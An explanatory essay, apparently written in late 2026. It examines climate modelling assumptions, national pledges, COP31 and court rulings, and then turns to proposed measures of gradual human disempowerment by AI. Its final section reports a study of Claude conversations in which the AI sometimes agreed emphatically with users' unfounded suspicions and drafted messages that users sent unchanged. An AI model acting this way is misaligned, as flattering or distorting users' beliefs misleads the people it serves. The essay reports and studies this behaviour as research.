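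This answers fairly well the complaint that modellers hid the removal, but the scenarios still depend on it. All 24 new scenarios come from models that can use BECCS, and most come from models that can also use other methods, such as direct air capture and spreading crushed rock that absorbs CO2. Although the modelling teams were asked to protect food supplies and ecosystems, removal in the highest-ambition scenarios still reaches four times today's level by 2050.

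### Solar panels, batteries and the errors in their costs

While modellers were generous about carbon capture, they were much too pessimistic about solar power. Felix Creutzig and colleagues showed in 2017 that models had consistently underestimated how much solar capacity the world would build. Rupert Way and colleagues measured the cost error in 2022, using 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models for the decade from 2010. On average the models had solar costs falling by 2.6 percent a year, and none had them falling by as much as 6 percent. The actual fall was about 15 percent a year. Over ten years,

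- 2.6 percent a year makes solar power 23 percent cheaper,
- 6 percent a year makes it 46 percent cheaper, and
- 15 percent a year makes it 80 percent cheaper.

Batteries followed a similar course. In 2015 Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson found that the cost of battery packs for electric cars had fallen from over 1,000 dollars per kilowatt-hour in 2007 to about 410 dollars in 2014. They put the leading manufacturers' costs at about 300 dollars, well below what most of the literature had reported. By 2024 the average was about 115 dollars, according to the research company BloombergNEF.

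Part of the error came from the way models treat learning. The cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, a tenfold increase in production cuts it by about half:

10^(log₂ 0.8) ≈ 0.48.

If a modeller limits how fast solar power can expand, perhaps to reflect the difficulty of running a grid on it, the model builds fewer panels. Modelled costs then fall less, because they depend on experience gained from building panels, and the higher costs seem to justify building fewer. Some teams also set a minimum cost for solar, and real costs later fell below several of these minimums.

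Modellers can partly defend their solar projections. Much of the fall in solar costs followed from German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy, which a model of cost-minimising investors would not have predicted in 2010. Creutzig and colleagues agreed that such support had been crucial. Panels are also only one part of a power system that has to work at night and in winter, so some caution about the total cost was reasonable. But the projections all missed in the same direction, and even the most optimistic was far from the result, which is harder to defend.

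These errors also affect how much carbon removal the models use. If solar power looks too expensive and carbon capture too cheap, a cost-minimising model will burn more fuel now and remove more CO2 later. Newer models have corrected much of this. Gunnar Luderer and colleagues updated the costs in REMIND in 2022 and limited both bioenergy and removal. Electricity then supplied about two-thirds of final energy by 2050 in a 1.5°C scenario, three times its current share and well above its share in earlier scenarios. Way and colleagues extrapolated past cost trends instead of using the models' assumptions, and found that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save the world trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage avoided.

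The AR6 collection includes both old and new assumptions. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares renewable costs with 741 AR6 scenarios for solar and 516 for wind, and notes that many of them date from well before the 2022 report. It excludes five scenarios in which the total cost of investing in solar power was negative. Old cost assumptions can also distort the high end of the range by overstating the likely emissions of a world without climate policy. Like van Vuuren and colleagues, JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) considers the highest-warming scenarios less plausible now that solar and wind have grown so fast.

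Even with cheaper solar power, the scenarios still rely on carbon removal. In the highest-ambition scenarios of 2026, which use the latest versions of the models, emissions equivalent to 18.6 Gt of CO2 a year remain in 2050, from sources such as farming, aviation and heavy industry. The world also needs removal to bring the temperature back down after it passes 1.5°C.

### Regional gaps inside the scenarios

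Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, analysed 556 AR6 scenarios for 1.5 and 2°C that divide the world into ten regions. In all of them, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. Kanitkar and Jayaraman report in a follow-up that, in the 1.5°C scenarios, income per person rises from about 3,000 dollars in 2020 to 9,000 in 2050 in sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, and from 55,000 to 72,000 in the richest region.

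The ratio of income in the richest region to income in the poorest falls from 18 to 8 over thirty years, which is considerable convergence. But the gap in dollars widens from 52,000 to 63,000, and average income in sub-Saharan Africa in 2050 is still below the 2020 world average. People in North America and the rich Pacific countries also burn the most fossil fuel per head in 2050. When the warming limit is loosened from 1.5 to 2°C, most of the extra fossil fuel goes to rich regions.

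The burden of cutting emissions is uneven too. In the two model families that supply the most scenarios, sub-Saharan Africa cuts its emissions fastest between 2020 and 2030. Developing countries also provide 65 to 84 percent of the carbon storage before net zero, depending on the model. Much of that storage needs land, and Kanitkar and Jayaraman cite studies in which the stricter scenarios put more people at risk of hunger.

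They blame the structure of the models as well as the inputs. A least-cost model cuts emissions wherever a tonne is cheapest, which is often in a poor country. Many models that maximise welfare also use Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Without them, a model would send money from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar adds more welfare to a poor person. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, it is worth about 18 times as much at an income of 3,000 dollars as at 55,000. The Negishi weights cancel this out by counting the welfare of the richer person 18 times as heavily, so a transfer produces no gain in the model. Modellers adopted them so that a study of climate policy would not turn into a plan for redistributing the world's income. The current distribution therefore counts as the right starting point.

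One answer to concerns about fairness is that a least-cost pathway shows where to cut emissions and leaves open who should pay. If a cut costs 20 dollars a tonne in Kenya and 80 in Germany, Germany could pay Kenya 40 dollars a tonne to make it, and both would be better off. This is a sound argument for efficiency, but most published pathways include cuts like Kenya's without the payments. The IPCC warned in its 2022 summary that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and Kanitkar and Jayaraman found that people who quote the results usually omit this warning.

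Scheifinger and colleagues translated five theories of justice into tests of how each region's consumption of meat, housing energy and transport energy changes over time. The prioritarian pattern, in which the worst-off regions gain most, was the most common. It appeared both in models that solve the whole century together and in models that solve one period at a time. The team found no sign that the solving method prevented fairer results, and concluded that the outcome depends mostly on the storylines fed into the models, above all SSP2, the middle-of-the-road pathway.

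If that is right, modellers can produce fairer futures without rebuilding their models. Several members of the team work at IIASA, which has its own model in the collection, but the finding is plausible because population and income are usually inputs to the models. It contradicts the Indian researchers less than it may seem to, because a scenario can pass the prioritarian test when poor regions gain the most and still end with an eightfold gap in income. Scheifinger and colleagues also didn't test income or who pays for the cuts.

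The same study found that futures with limited or lower consumption were the rarest. No scenario kept meat consumption in every region below a ceiling slightly above the World Health Organization's recommended level. Most scenarios assume continued economic growth everywhere, including in countries that are already rich. In 2021 Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen used a simple energy model to explore futures with shrinking output. These futures needed less carbon removal and slower technological change than the IPCC's pathways, but Keyßer and Lenzen accepted that such futures would be politically very difficult.

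The political difficulty of low growth is a reason to doubt that it will happen, but a weak reason to leave it out of a collection meant to explore possibilities. Removing 15 Gt of CO2 a year, as some scenarios do, would also be politically difficult. A low-growth scenario would have to treat regions differently, since halting growth in sub-Saharan Africa at 3,000 dollars a head would be indefensible. In 2018, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues found a middle course, a scenario in which incomes keep rising but better buildings, vehicles and appliances reduce the world's energy use by about 40 percent by 2050, and warming stays within 1.5°C without BECCS.

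### Did the models put removal on the agenda?

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relation between climate science and politics, argued in 2017 and 2018 that the IPCC's pathways help create the futures they describe. When almost every published pathway to 2°C includes BECCS, this speculative technology starts to look like a normal part of policy, and options that nobody has modelled are no longer discussed.

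The clearest support for this is the 43 percent cut by 2030 that governments in Dubai said the 1.5°C limit requires. Kanitkar and Jayaraman found that governments had already turned this projection into a requirement at the 2022 climate conference in Egypt, as they had with a similar figure in Glasgow in 2021. The cuts became a global benchmark, although they were calculated by a group of mostly least-cost models, using assumptions about growth and carbon removal that few delegates had seen.

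For carbon removal, the order of events mostly suggests that temperature targets shaped the scenarios, rather than the reverse. The European Union had had its 2°C limit for five years when Michael Obersteiner and colleagues proposed BECCS in 2001, as a safeguard in case climate change turned out worse than expected. In 2007, researchers met in the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout to choose the standard emission paths for the next round of climate modelling. European policymakers wanted one compatible with 2°C. The lowest candidate relied on BECCS and came from a single model, IMAGE, so before accepting it, the participants asked a panel to check that other teams could reproduce it. The IPCC's way of sorting scenarios also followed policy. Kikstra and colleagues note that it first grouped them directly by temperature in 2018, after governments had adopted temperature limits in Cancun and Paris.

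Arithmetic also supports this reading. Once the carbon budget for a limit is nearly gone, meeting the limit requires extremely fast cuts or carbon removal, no matter who does the calculation. Some removal therefore followed from keeping the limits while emissions rose.

But the amount of removal and the choice of BECCS came from discount rates, cost estimates and the short list of methods built into the models, not from the limits themselves. The scenario by Grubler and colleagues shows that other choices were possible. The models probably also helped the limits survive, as Geden had complained. Anderson and Peters pointed out that, by 2015, studies suggested an even chance of meeting the 1.5°C limit was impossible without significant removal. If modellers had refused to include removal, they would have had to tell the Paris conference that the limit the islands wanted could not be met. Governments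 might still have adopted it, but they would have known much more clearly what they were promising.

Beck and Mahony's argument therefore fits what governments say better than what they do. Governments have kept a temperature limit that depends on carbon removal, but they haven't pledged most of that removal. Edwards and colleagues found that only about a third of countries mention the newer removal methods in their mid-century strategies. Countries' pledges add up to 3.6 Gt of removal a year by 2050, compared with 8.8 Gt in the highest-ambition scenarios.

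## From the global limit to national pledges, and whether it changed emissions

The Paris Agreement sets a global temperature limit but leaves each country to decide how much it will emit. Each must submit a climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and replace it every five years with a stronger one. Countries must also take measures aimed at meeting their pledges, but the agreement does not require them to succeed. The earlier Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would leave.

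Every five years, governments hold a global stocktake, in which they compare the total of what countries have done and pledged with the temperature limit. They assess only collective progress, so they can conclude that the world is off track without identifying the countries that are falling short. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports doubts about when the IPCC will finish the assessment that should inform that next stocktake.

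The agreement also calls for emissions and removals to balance in the second half of the century. Governments have turned this into national net-zero dates, such as 2050 for the European Union and Britain, 2060 for China and 2070 for India. Most of the politicians who chose these dates will have left office long before the deadlines.

### The emissions gap

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates every year how far the pledges fall short. It estimates world emissions in a future year if countries keep their pledges, and subtracts the emissions in a scenario that meets the limit. The world emitted 58.4 Gt of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as CO2 equivalents. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the latest pledges would cut this by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, while UNEP's 1.5°C scenario needs a cut of 45 percent. With the stronger pledges, some of which depend on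 foreign aid, the sum is roughly

58.4 × 0.85 − 58.4 × 0.55 ≈ 50 − 32 = 18 Gt.

UNEP's own figure is 16 Gt, presumably because its scenarios start from slightly different emissions. For 2°C the gap is 6 Gt.

The UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) shows that the 1.5°C gap would have been 25 Gt by the previous year's standard. That standard came from a scenario in which deep cuts began in 2020. UNEP replaced it with one in which they begin in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The change was reasonable, since nobody can now make the cuts the old scenario assumed, but it reduced the gap by 9 Gt without any reduction in emissions. The new scenario also requires emissions to fall faster, by 5.7 percent a year until 2035 instead of 5.0 percent.

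### Dividing 130 Gt

The gap is a global figure too, and no treaty says how to share it out. The 130 Gt carbon budget for 1.5°C shows how much the method of sharing matters. China has about 17 percent of the world's people and emits 32 percent of its fossil CO2, according to We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026). Its share is

- by population, 0.17 × 130 ≈ 22 Gt,
- by current emissions, 0.32 × 130 ≈ 42 Gt.

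China emits about 12 Gt of fossil CO2 a year, so its share by population would last less than two years and its share by current emissions about three and a half. This calculation leaves out emissions from deforestation, which the budget also has to cover. The United States, with about 4 percent of the world's people and 13 percent of its emissions, would get 5 Gt by population and 17 Gt by current emissions. India, with 18 percent of the people and 8 to 9 percent of the emissions, would get 23 Gt by population and 11 Gt by current emissions.

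If each of the three picks the method that suits it best, together they claim 82 Gt, which leaves 48 Gt for the other 61 percent of humanity. Dividing by current emissions favours the countries that pollute most today, while dividing by population ignores past emissions, which matter a great deal for countries that industrialised early. The United States has emitted about 440 of the roughly 1,900 Gt of fossil CO2 released since 1850. If each country's share of past and future emissions together had to match its share of today's population, the American allowance would be about 85 Gt, and the country would already have exceeded it by some 350 Gt, well over twice what is left for the whole world.

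None of these methods is simply correct. But a country that doesn't state its method has in effect chosen one, because the emissions it pledges take up part of the budget.

### Pledges and politics in late 2026

UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. With additional net-zero targets, it expects about 2.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, estimates 2.7, 2.6 and 1.9°C for the same three cases, Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports. The best case depends almost entirely on promises for the 2050s and later.

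The outlook under national pledges has worsened since UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C. Anne Olhoff, an author of the 2026 report, attributed the change to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026, and the Trump administration announced the same month that it would also leave the underlying 1992 treaty. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, but the country's fossil emissions are projected to fall by 1.3 percent in 2026.

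The withdrawal also distorted a second statistic, the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver. The gap appeared to narrow in 2026, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. Even a country on track to meet its pledge may not be doing much. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) pointed out that such countries have typically pledged less than current trends would achieve anyway.

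Governments could not agree on a response at COP31, the climate conference that ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026. The Turkish and Australian chairs had proposed an overall political statement, the Antalya Pact. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged the coming overshoot and mentioned carbon capture but not fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, so governments adopted no collective statement reaffirming the 1.5°C limit.

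Who was to blame is disputed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, accuse the European Union of threatening to walk out over the wording on fossil fuels when many developing countries were ready to accept a text that gave them little money. Negotiators also failed to agree on guidance for what a national pledge should contain. Such guidance might have done more than another declaration to connect the pledges to the limit. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the world's final energy by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

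### What courts have done with the limit

Judges have gone further than negotiators in connecting the global limit to individual countries. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion that the General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by the Pacific state of Vanuatu. The judges treated 1.5°C as the primary goal, although the Paris Agreement names "well below 2°C" first, because governments had committed to 1.5°C in later decisions.

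The judges also held that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that the pledges together must be capable of meeting the goal. A country that does not take proper care to limit its emissions breaks international law and may owe compensation to those it harms. The judges found that much of this duty comes from customary law, which also binds countries that have left the climate treaties. By that reasoning, the United States still has much of this duty despite its withdrawal.

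However, the advisory opinion isn't binding and contains no formula for a country's share. National and regional courts have had to find a formula or decide cases without one.

- In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent between 1990 and 2020. The 25 percent was the bottom of a range that the IPCC had reported in 2007 for industrialised countries under a 2°C limit. The Netherlands narrowly complied, with help from the pandemic.
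- In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered a national budget of 6.7 Gt, which government advisers had derived from population and a limit of 1.75°C. The judges thought the figure too uncertain to strike down the 2030 target. But the law would have let people use up nearly all of it by 2030, and they ruled that this pushed too much of the burden onto later years. Parliament raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent and moved climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.
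- In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because it had never set a national carbon budget or an equivalent limit.
- Later that year a Dutch appeals court cancelled an order that Shell cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. The judges agreed that the company had a duty to cut, but could find no agreed percentage for a single oil company.

These cases give the limit some of the force that the treaty left out, but only where published figures apply to the defendant. The Dutch government lost because there was a published range for countries like the Netherlands, while Shell won because there was nothing comparable for companies.

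### How far the target changed emissions

Projections of warming have fallen since 2015. UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C when the Paris Agreement was adopted, compared with 2.8°C now under current policies, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in the decline.

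Some of the improvement exists only on paper. Of the 0.3°C by which UNEP lowered its projections in 2025, a third came from a change in method, as Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* explains. Climate Action Tracker's figures are useful here because one group produced both sets:

| Case | Warming in 2100, estimated in December 2015 | Estimated in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
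| Current policies | 3.6°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges for the next 10 to 15 years | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Expected warming under actual policies fell by 0.9°C, while expected warming under the pledges hardly changed. Policy and cheap technology seem to have caught up with the pledges governments made in 2015, whereas Paris's designers had hoped that each round of stronger pledges would lead to stronger policies. The main change in governments' promises was the addition of net-zero dates, which the table leaves out.

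Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since. If the earlier rate had continued, the world would have emitted about 64 Gt in 2025, or 5 to 6 Gt more than it did. The Paris Agreement does not explain all of that difference, because China's emissions had already levelled off around 2013, after a decade of very rapid growth in coal use, and the pandemic interrupted the later period. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 Gt, while 124 others added 7.2 Gt.

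National policy clearly reduced emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries and estimated in 2020 that climate laws had lowered the world's CO2 emissions in 2016 by about 5.9 Gt. The Paris Agreement came into force only in November 2016, so it can't have caused most of those laws. In a stricter test in 2024, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues searched 1,500 policies in 41 countries for sudden large drops in emissions and found 63, totalling 0.6 to 1.8 Gt. Neither study measures how much the temperature limit contributed, because governments may also pass climate laws for cleaner air or cheaper energy.

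The effect of the Paris Agreement is just as hard to separate from that of technology. Clean power capacity has grown three times as fast since 2015 as forecasters expected, according to the Polish site GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026). We Demain reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric cars avoided about 0.5 Gt of CO2 in 2026 and offset two-thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would have caused. But the German subsidies and Chinese factories that made solar panels cheap were in place well before the agreement. It may still have persuaded investors that the market would keep growing, but nobody can observe what they would have built without it.

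Researchers normally estimate an agreement's effect by comparing countries that joined with similar countries that did not. They could do this for the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets only for industrialised countries, but their results conflict. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler found very little effect in 2017, while Nada Maamoun found in 2019 that the protocol had cut those countries' emissions by about 7 percent. The Paris Agreement has no comparison group because nearly every country joined it.

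A 2016 laboratory experiment offers weak evidence. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of people pay into a common fund to avoid a shared loss, in a game modelled on the Paris system. When players could review each other's pledges, they set higher targets and promised more, but paid in hardly any more money.

The global limit has most clearly influenced laws. The IPCC report on 1.5°C linked that limit to net zero CO2 around 2050. Britain's official climate advisers cited the report and the Paris Agreement when they recommended a net-zero target in May 2019. Within weeks, and less than four years after the Paris Agreement was adopted, Parliament replaced its older target of an 80 percent cut. The limit's effect on British emissions is harder to show, because they had already fallen by over 40 percent since 1990, much of it from replacing coal. The limit probably sped up national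 policy somewhat, but no study can measure how many tonnes of emissions this avoided.

### A limit that is about to be missed

Since the summer of 2026, the argument has shifted to what purpose the 1.5°C limit serves after the world has passed it. UNEP published a report on overshoot in September. In the foreword, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above", according to Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*.

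Shinichiro Asayama, Oliver Geden and others warned in 2019 against tying policy to a limit that the world might soon exceed, because people may give up, or stop believing the warnings, when a climate deadline passes and life goes on. Talk of overshoot carries a different risk, because it can make missing the limit sound like part of the plan. In a statement titled *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the research institute Climate Analytics complained that UNEP's report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. The draft in Antalya hardly mentioned it either.

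Others think the limit is still useful. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, insisted that "overshoot is not surrender". Bill Hare, the head of Climate Analytics, said that the coming breach was no excuse for defeatism. Without a fixed number, nobody could say how large the excess is or whether it is shrinking. The limit also keeps its legal role, since a country that has helped to break it still has the duties that the judges derived from it.

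Hardly anyone has measured how the public or governments react to passing a climate limit, so both sides are partly guessing. The loss of credibility probably depends on what people expected. Those who heard that disaster would strike suddenly at 1.5°C will have reason to doubt the next warning, unlike those who heard that every tenth of a degree matters.

A promise to return below the limit after exceeding it is weaker than a promise to stay below it. It relies on removing about 320 Gt of CO2 over the century, roughly eight years of emissions at today's rate, and UNEP is unsure that this is possible. Voters can't hold anyone now in government to a temperature in 2100, but they can check whether emissions have fallen by 18 percent in 2030 and 45 percent in 2035, as the new scenario requires.

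## Proposed measures of human disempowerment

Governments are about to miss the 1.5°C limit, and they will know by how much. People who worry about gradual disempowerment have no comparable measure to track. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the fullest statement of that worry, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them.

### How people could lose influence without any AI disobeying

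People steer large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without intending it may matter more. Companies need workers, so they pay wages, which the workers spend on what they want. By their figures, wages make up about 60 percent of output in the United States, and consumer spending about 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives rulers a reason to educate people and some reason to listen to them. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas need people to spread them too, so creeds that ruined their followers tended to die out.

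AI could end this dependence even if every system does what its owner asks. When companies replace staff with cheaper software, less of their revenue reaches households as wages. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and the police rely on machines that never refuse an order. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that keep people in these roles fall behind those that replace them.

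The state could tax the profits and share them out, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state than citizens whose taxes fund it. They cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can ignore their citizens. The historical evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil income had generally not made countries less democratic in the long run, and Norway has stayed a democracy throughout its oil boom. But even oil states have needed people to staff their armies and ministries, so the comparison may understate how much AI could weaken citizens' influence.

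In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while directing less of what happens. Suppose people decide how to spend all 100 units of an economy's output. If their spending doubles to 200 while output grows to 1,000, they are twice as rich but direct only a fifth of the economy. The same can happen in culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better means of expression than ever but little influence on the countries around them. In politics, citizens might still vote while politicians depend on AI to tell them what the law says and what to change.

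In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, and states could adopt rules that no human understands. Ordinary statistics on income or hunger would show this hardship, but they would not show relative disempowerment, because most of these statistics would be improving.

### Doubts about the argument

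80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from a career-advice organisation, lists several reasons for doubt. One is that AI systems that really follow instructions would help people notice the danger and deal with it. That is plausible for mistakes made out of ignorance, but less reassuring where competition is the cause, because a company may know that automation weakens everyone's customers and still gain by automating first. Governments have had good advice about the climate since 1990 and have struggled to act on it. But AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

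Another doubt is whether AI that isn't scheming against people could lead to an existential catastrophe at all. This objection seems stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment. For people to go hungry in a rich economy, owners, voters and officials would all have to lose the power to redirect resources, and keep losing it after the harm became obvious. 80,000 Hours also says that some loss of control might be good, or that humanity might one day choose it. It is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

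People who own AI companies might keep their influence even if workers lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply from the researcher Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that today's owners could be displaced, although in England power passed to other people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the speed of the change. They argued in 2025 that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that much human work will shift to controlling AI. If they are right, institutions have time to adapt. This part of the disagreement is about facts, so good measurements could narrow it.

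### What could be counted

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each domain. Few of them exist as regular statistics.

| Domain | Proposed measure | Data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output | Official statistics |
| Economy | AI's share of output | No category for it in national accounts |
| Economy | Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys of AI use, but no count of decisions |
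| Economy | Spending by AI without supervision | No public total |
| Culture | Human share of widely consumed content | Estimates for a few platforms |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Surveys and some company data |
| State | Complexity of legislation | Researchers' counts for some countries |
| State | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Partial inventories, mostly civilian |
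| State | How well democratic mechanisms work | Occasional academic studies |

#### The economy

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to wages, salaries and benefits. It was about 54 percent for American businesses outside farming in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The 60 percent above covers the whole economy and uses a different definition.) Most of the fall since 2000 happened before 2013, when hardly any company could have replaced its office staff with AI.

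Labour's share can also change for reasons unrelated to human influence. Dongya Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that its long decline in America came largely from statisticians starting to count software and research as investment instead of a running cost. When gas prices soared in 2022, labour's share of Norwegian output dropped sharply, although Norwegians kept control of their state. The share could also hold steady while human influence fell, if companies paid people good salaries to approve whatever an AI system recommended.

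Kulveit and colleagues would therefore measure AI's share of output separately from labour and capital. National accounts can't currently provide this figure, because they count a company's payments for AI as part of its general costs or software investment. Prices would also distort the figure. If an AI service costing 2,000 dollars a year replaces an analyst who earned 80,000, the amount counted towards AI's share rises by only 2,000 dollars, although AI now does all of the analyst's work. A jump in the price of AI services would raise the share even if no more work were handed to AI.

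Counting corporate decisions is closer to what the argument is about, but it requires defining a decision. A bank's software may accept or refuse thousands of card payments a minute while its board considers one merger. Kulveit and colleagues limit the measure to major decisions, which helps, but a manager who signs every AI recommendation unread would still count as a human decision-maker. The closest existing count covers only online platforms. The European Union requires platforms to report each removal or restriction of content and whether software decided it alone, and the public database holds billions of entries. Many of these automated decisions come from simple filters whose rules people wrote and can change.

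#### Culture

Estimates of AI's share of content depend heavily on whether researchers count what is produced or what people consume. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new English-language articles on the web, but people wrote 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results. The music service Deezer reported the same year that AI made about a third of the tracks it received each day, but these tracks attracted roughly 0.5 percent of listening. Kulveit and colleagues sensibly specify "widely consumed" content. The software used to detect AI-made work for these estimates makes mistakes, especially with work that people and AI produce together.

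Even a perfect count of the share of content made by people would not measure who chooses what others see. If people make every film on a video site but an algorithm chooses what each viewer sees, the human share is still 100 percent. The share could also fall without people losing much influence, if writers used AI to express exactly what they meant.

Data on relationships with AI are equally hard to interpret. Common Sense Media, an American charity, found in 2025 that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. That figure includes both those who tried one once and those who talk to one every evening.

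#### The state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Researchers can measure complexity by counting words, cross-references or levels of subdivision. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues did this for American and German federal law and found substantial growth between 1994 and 2018, before AI could draft a usable statute. This measure can also miss AI's involvement. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a short ordinance on stolen water meters and only learned afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

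The United States has one of the better sources on AI's role in government. Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, over twice as many as the year before. Part of that increase may reflect better reporting. The count also gives a tool that transcribes meetings the same weight as one that helps decide who receives a benefit. Military and intelligence agencies don't have to take part, which is a serious gap because the argument depends heavily on soldiers and police who can refuse orders.

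#### Nothing to count from

Climate scientists measure warming from the average temperature for 1850–1900. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these societal systems have no external reference point for measuring how well they serve people. They describe today's systems as "fairly aligned" with human interests but don't quantify this. Some evidence suggests that ordinary people's influence was already limited. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of rich people and organised interests, they found that average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans wanted the same thing on most of these questions, so average citizens often got their way. If researchers can't agree on how much influence people had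 in 2002, they will find it hard to say how much AI has reduced it.

Kulveit and colleagues leave it to further research to find where any thresholds or tipping points lie. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and most of the measures above can't be interpreted without an answer. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face a similar difficulty in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They express the danger as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand.

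### Disempowerment in single conversations

The largest direct measurement so far concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrub, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really believe jobs matter more, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their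 position.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for a conversation to distort beliefs, judgments or actions. It grades each kind of potential from none to severe. It also grades four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

The conversations come from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these. Software grouped similar cases and summarised them, so the researchers never read users' conversations.

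Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Signs of severe vulnerability were more frequent, at about one in 300. At the rate for distorted beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential of that kind.

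Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health or society, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. The AI agreed emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that relatives were spying on them, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. Other users asked the AI to write complete messages to partners or family and apparently sent them unchanged.

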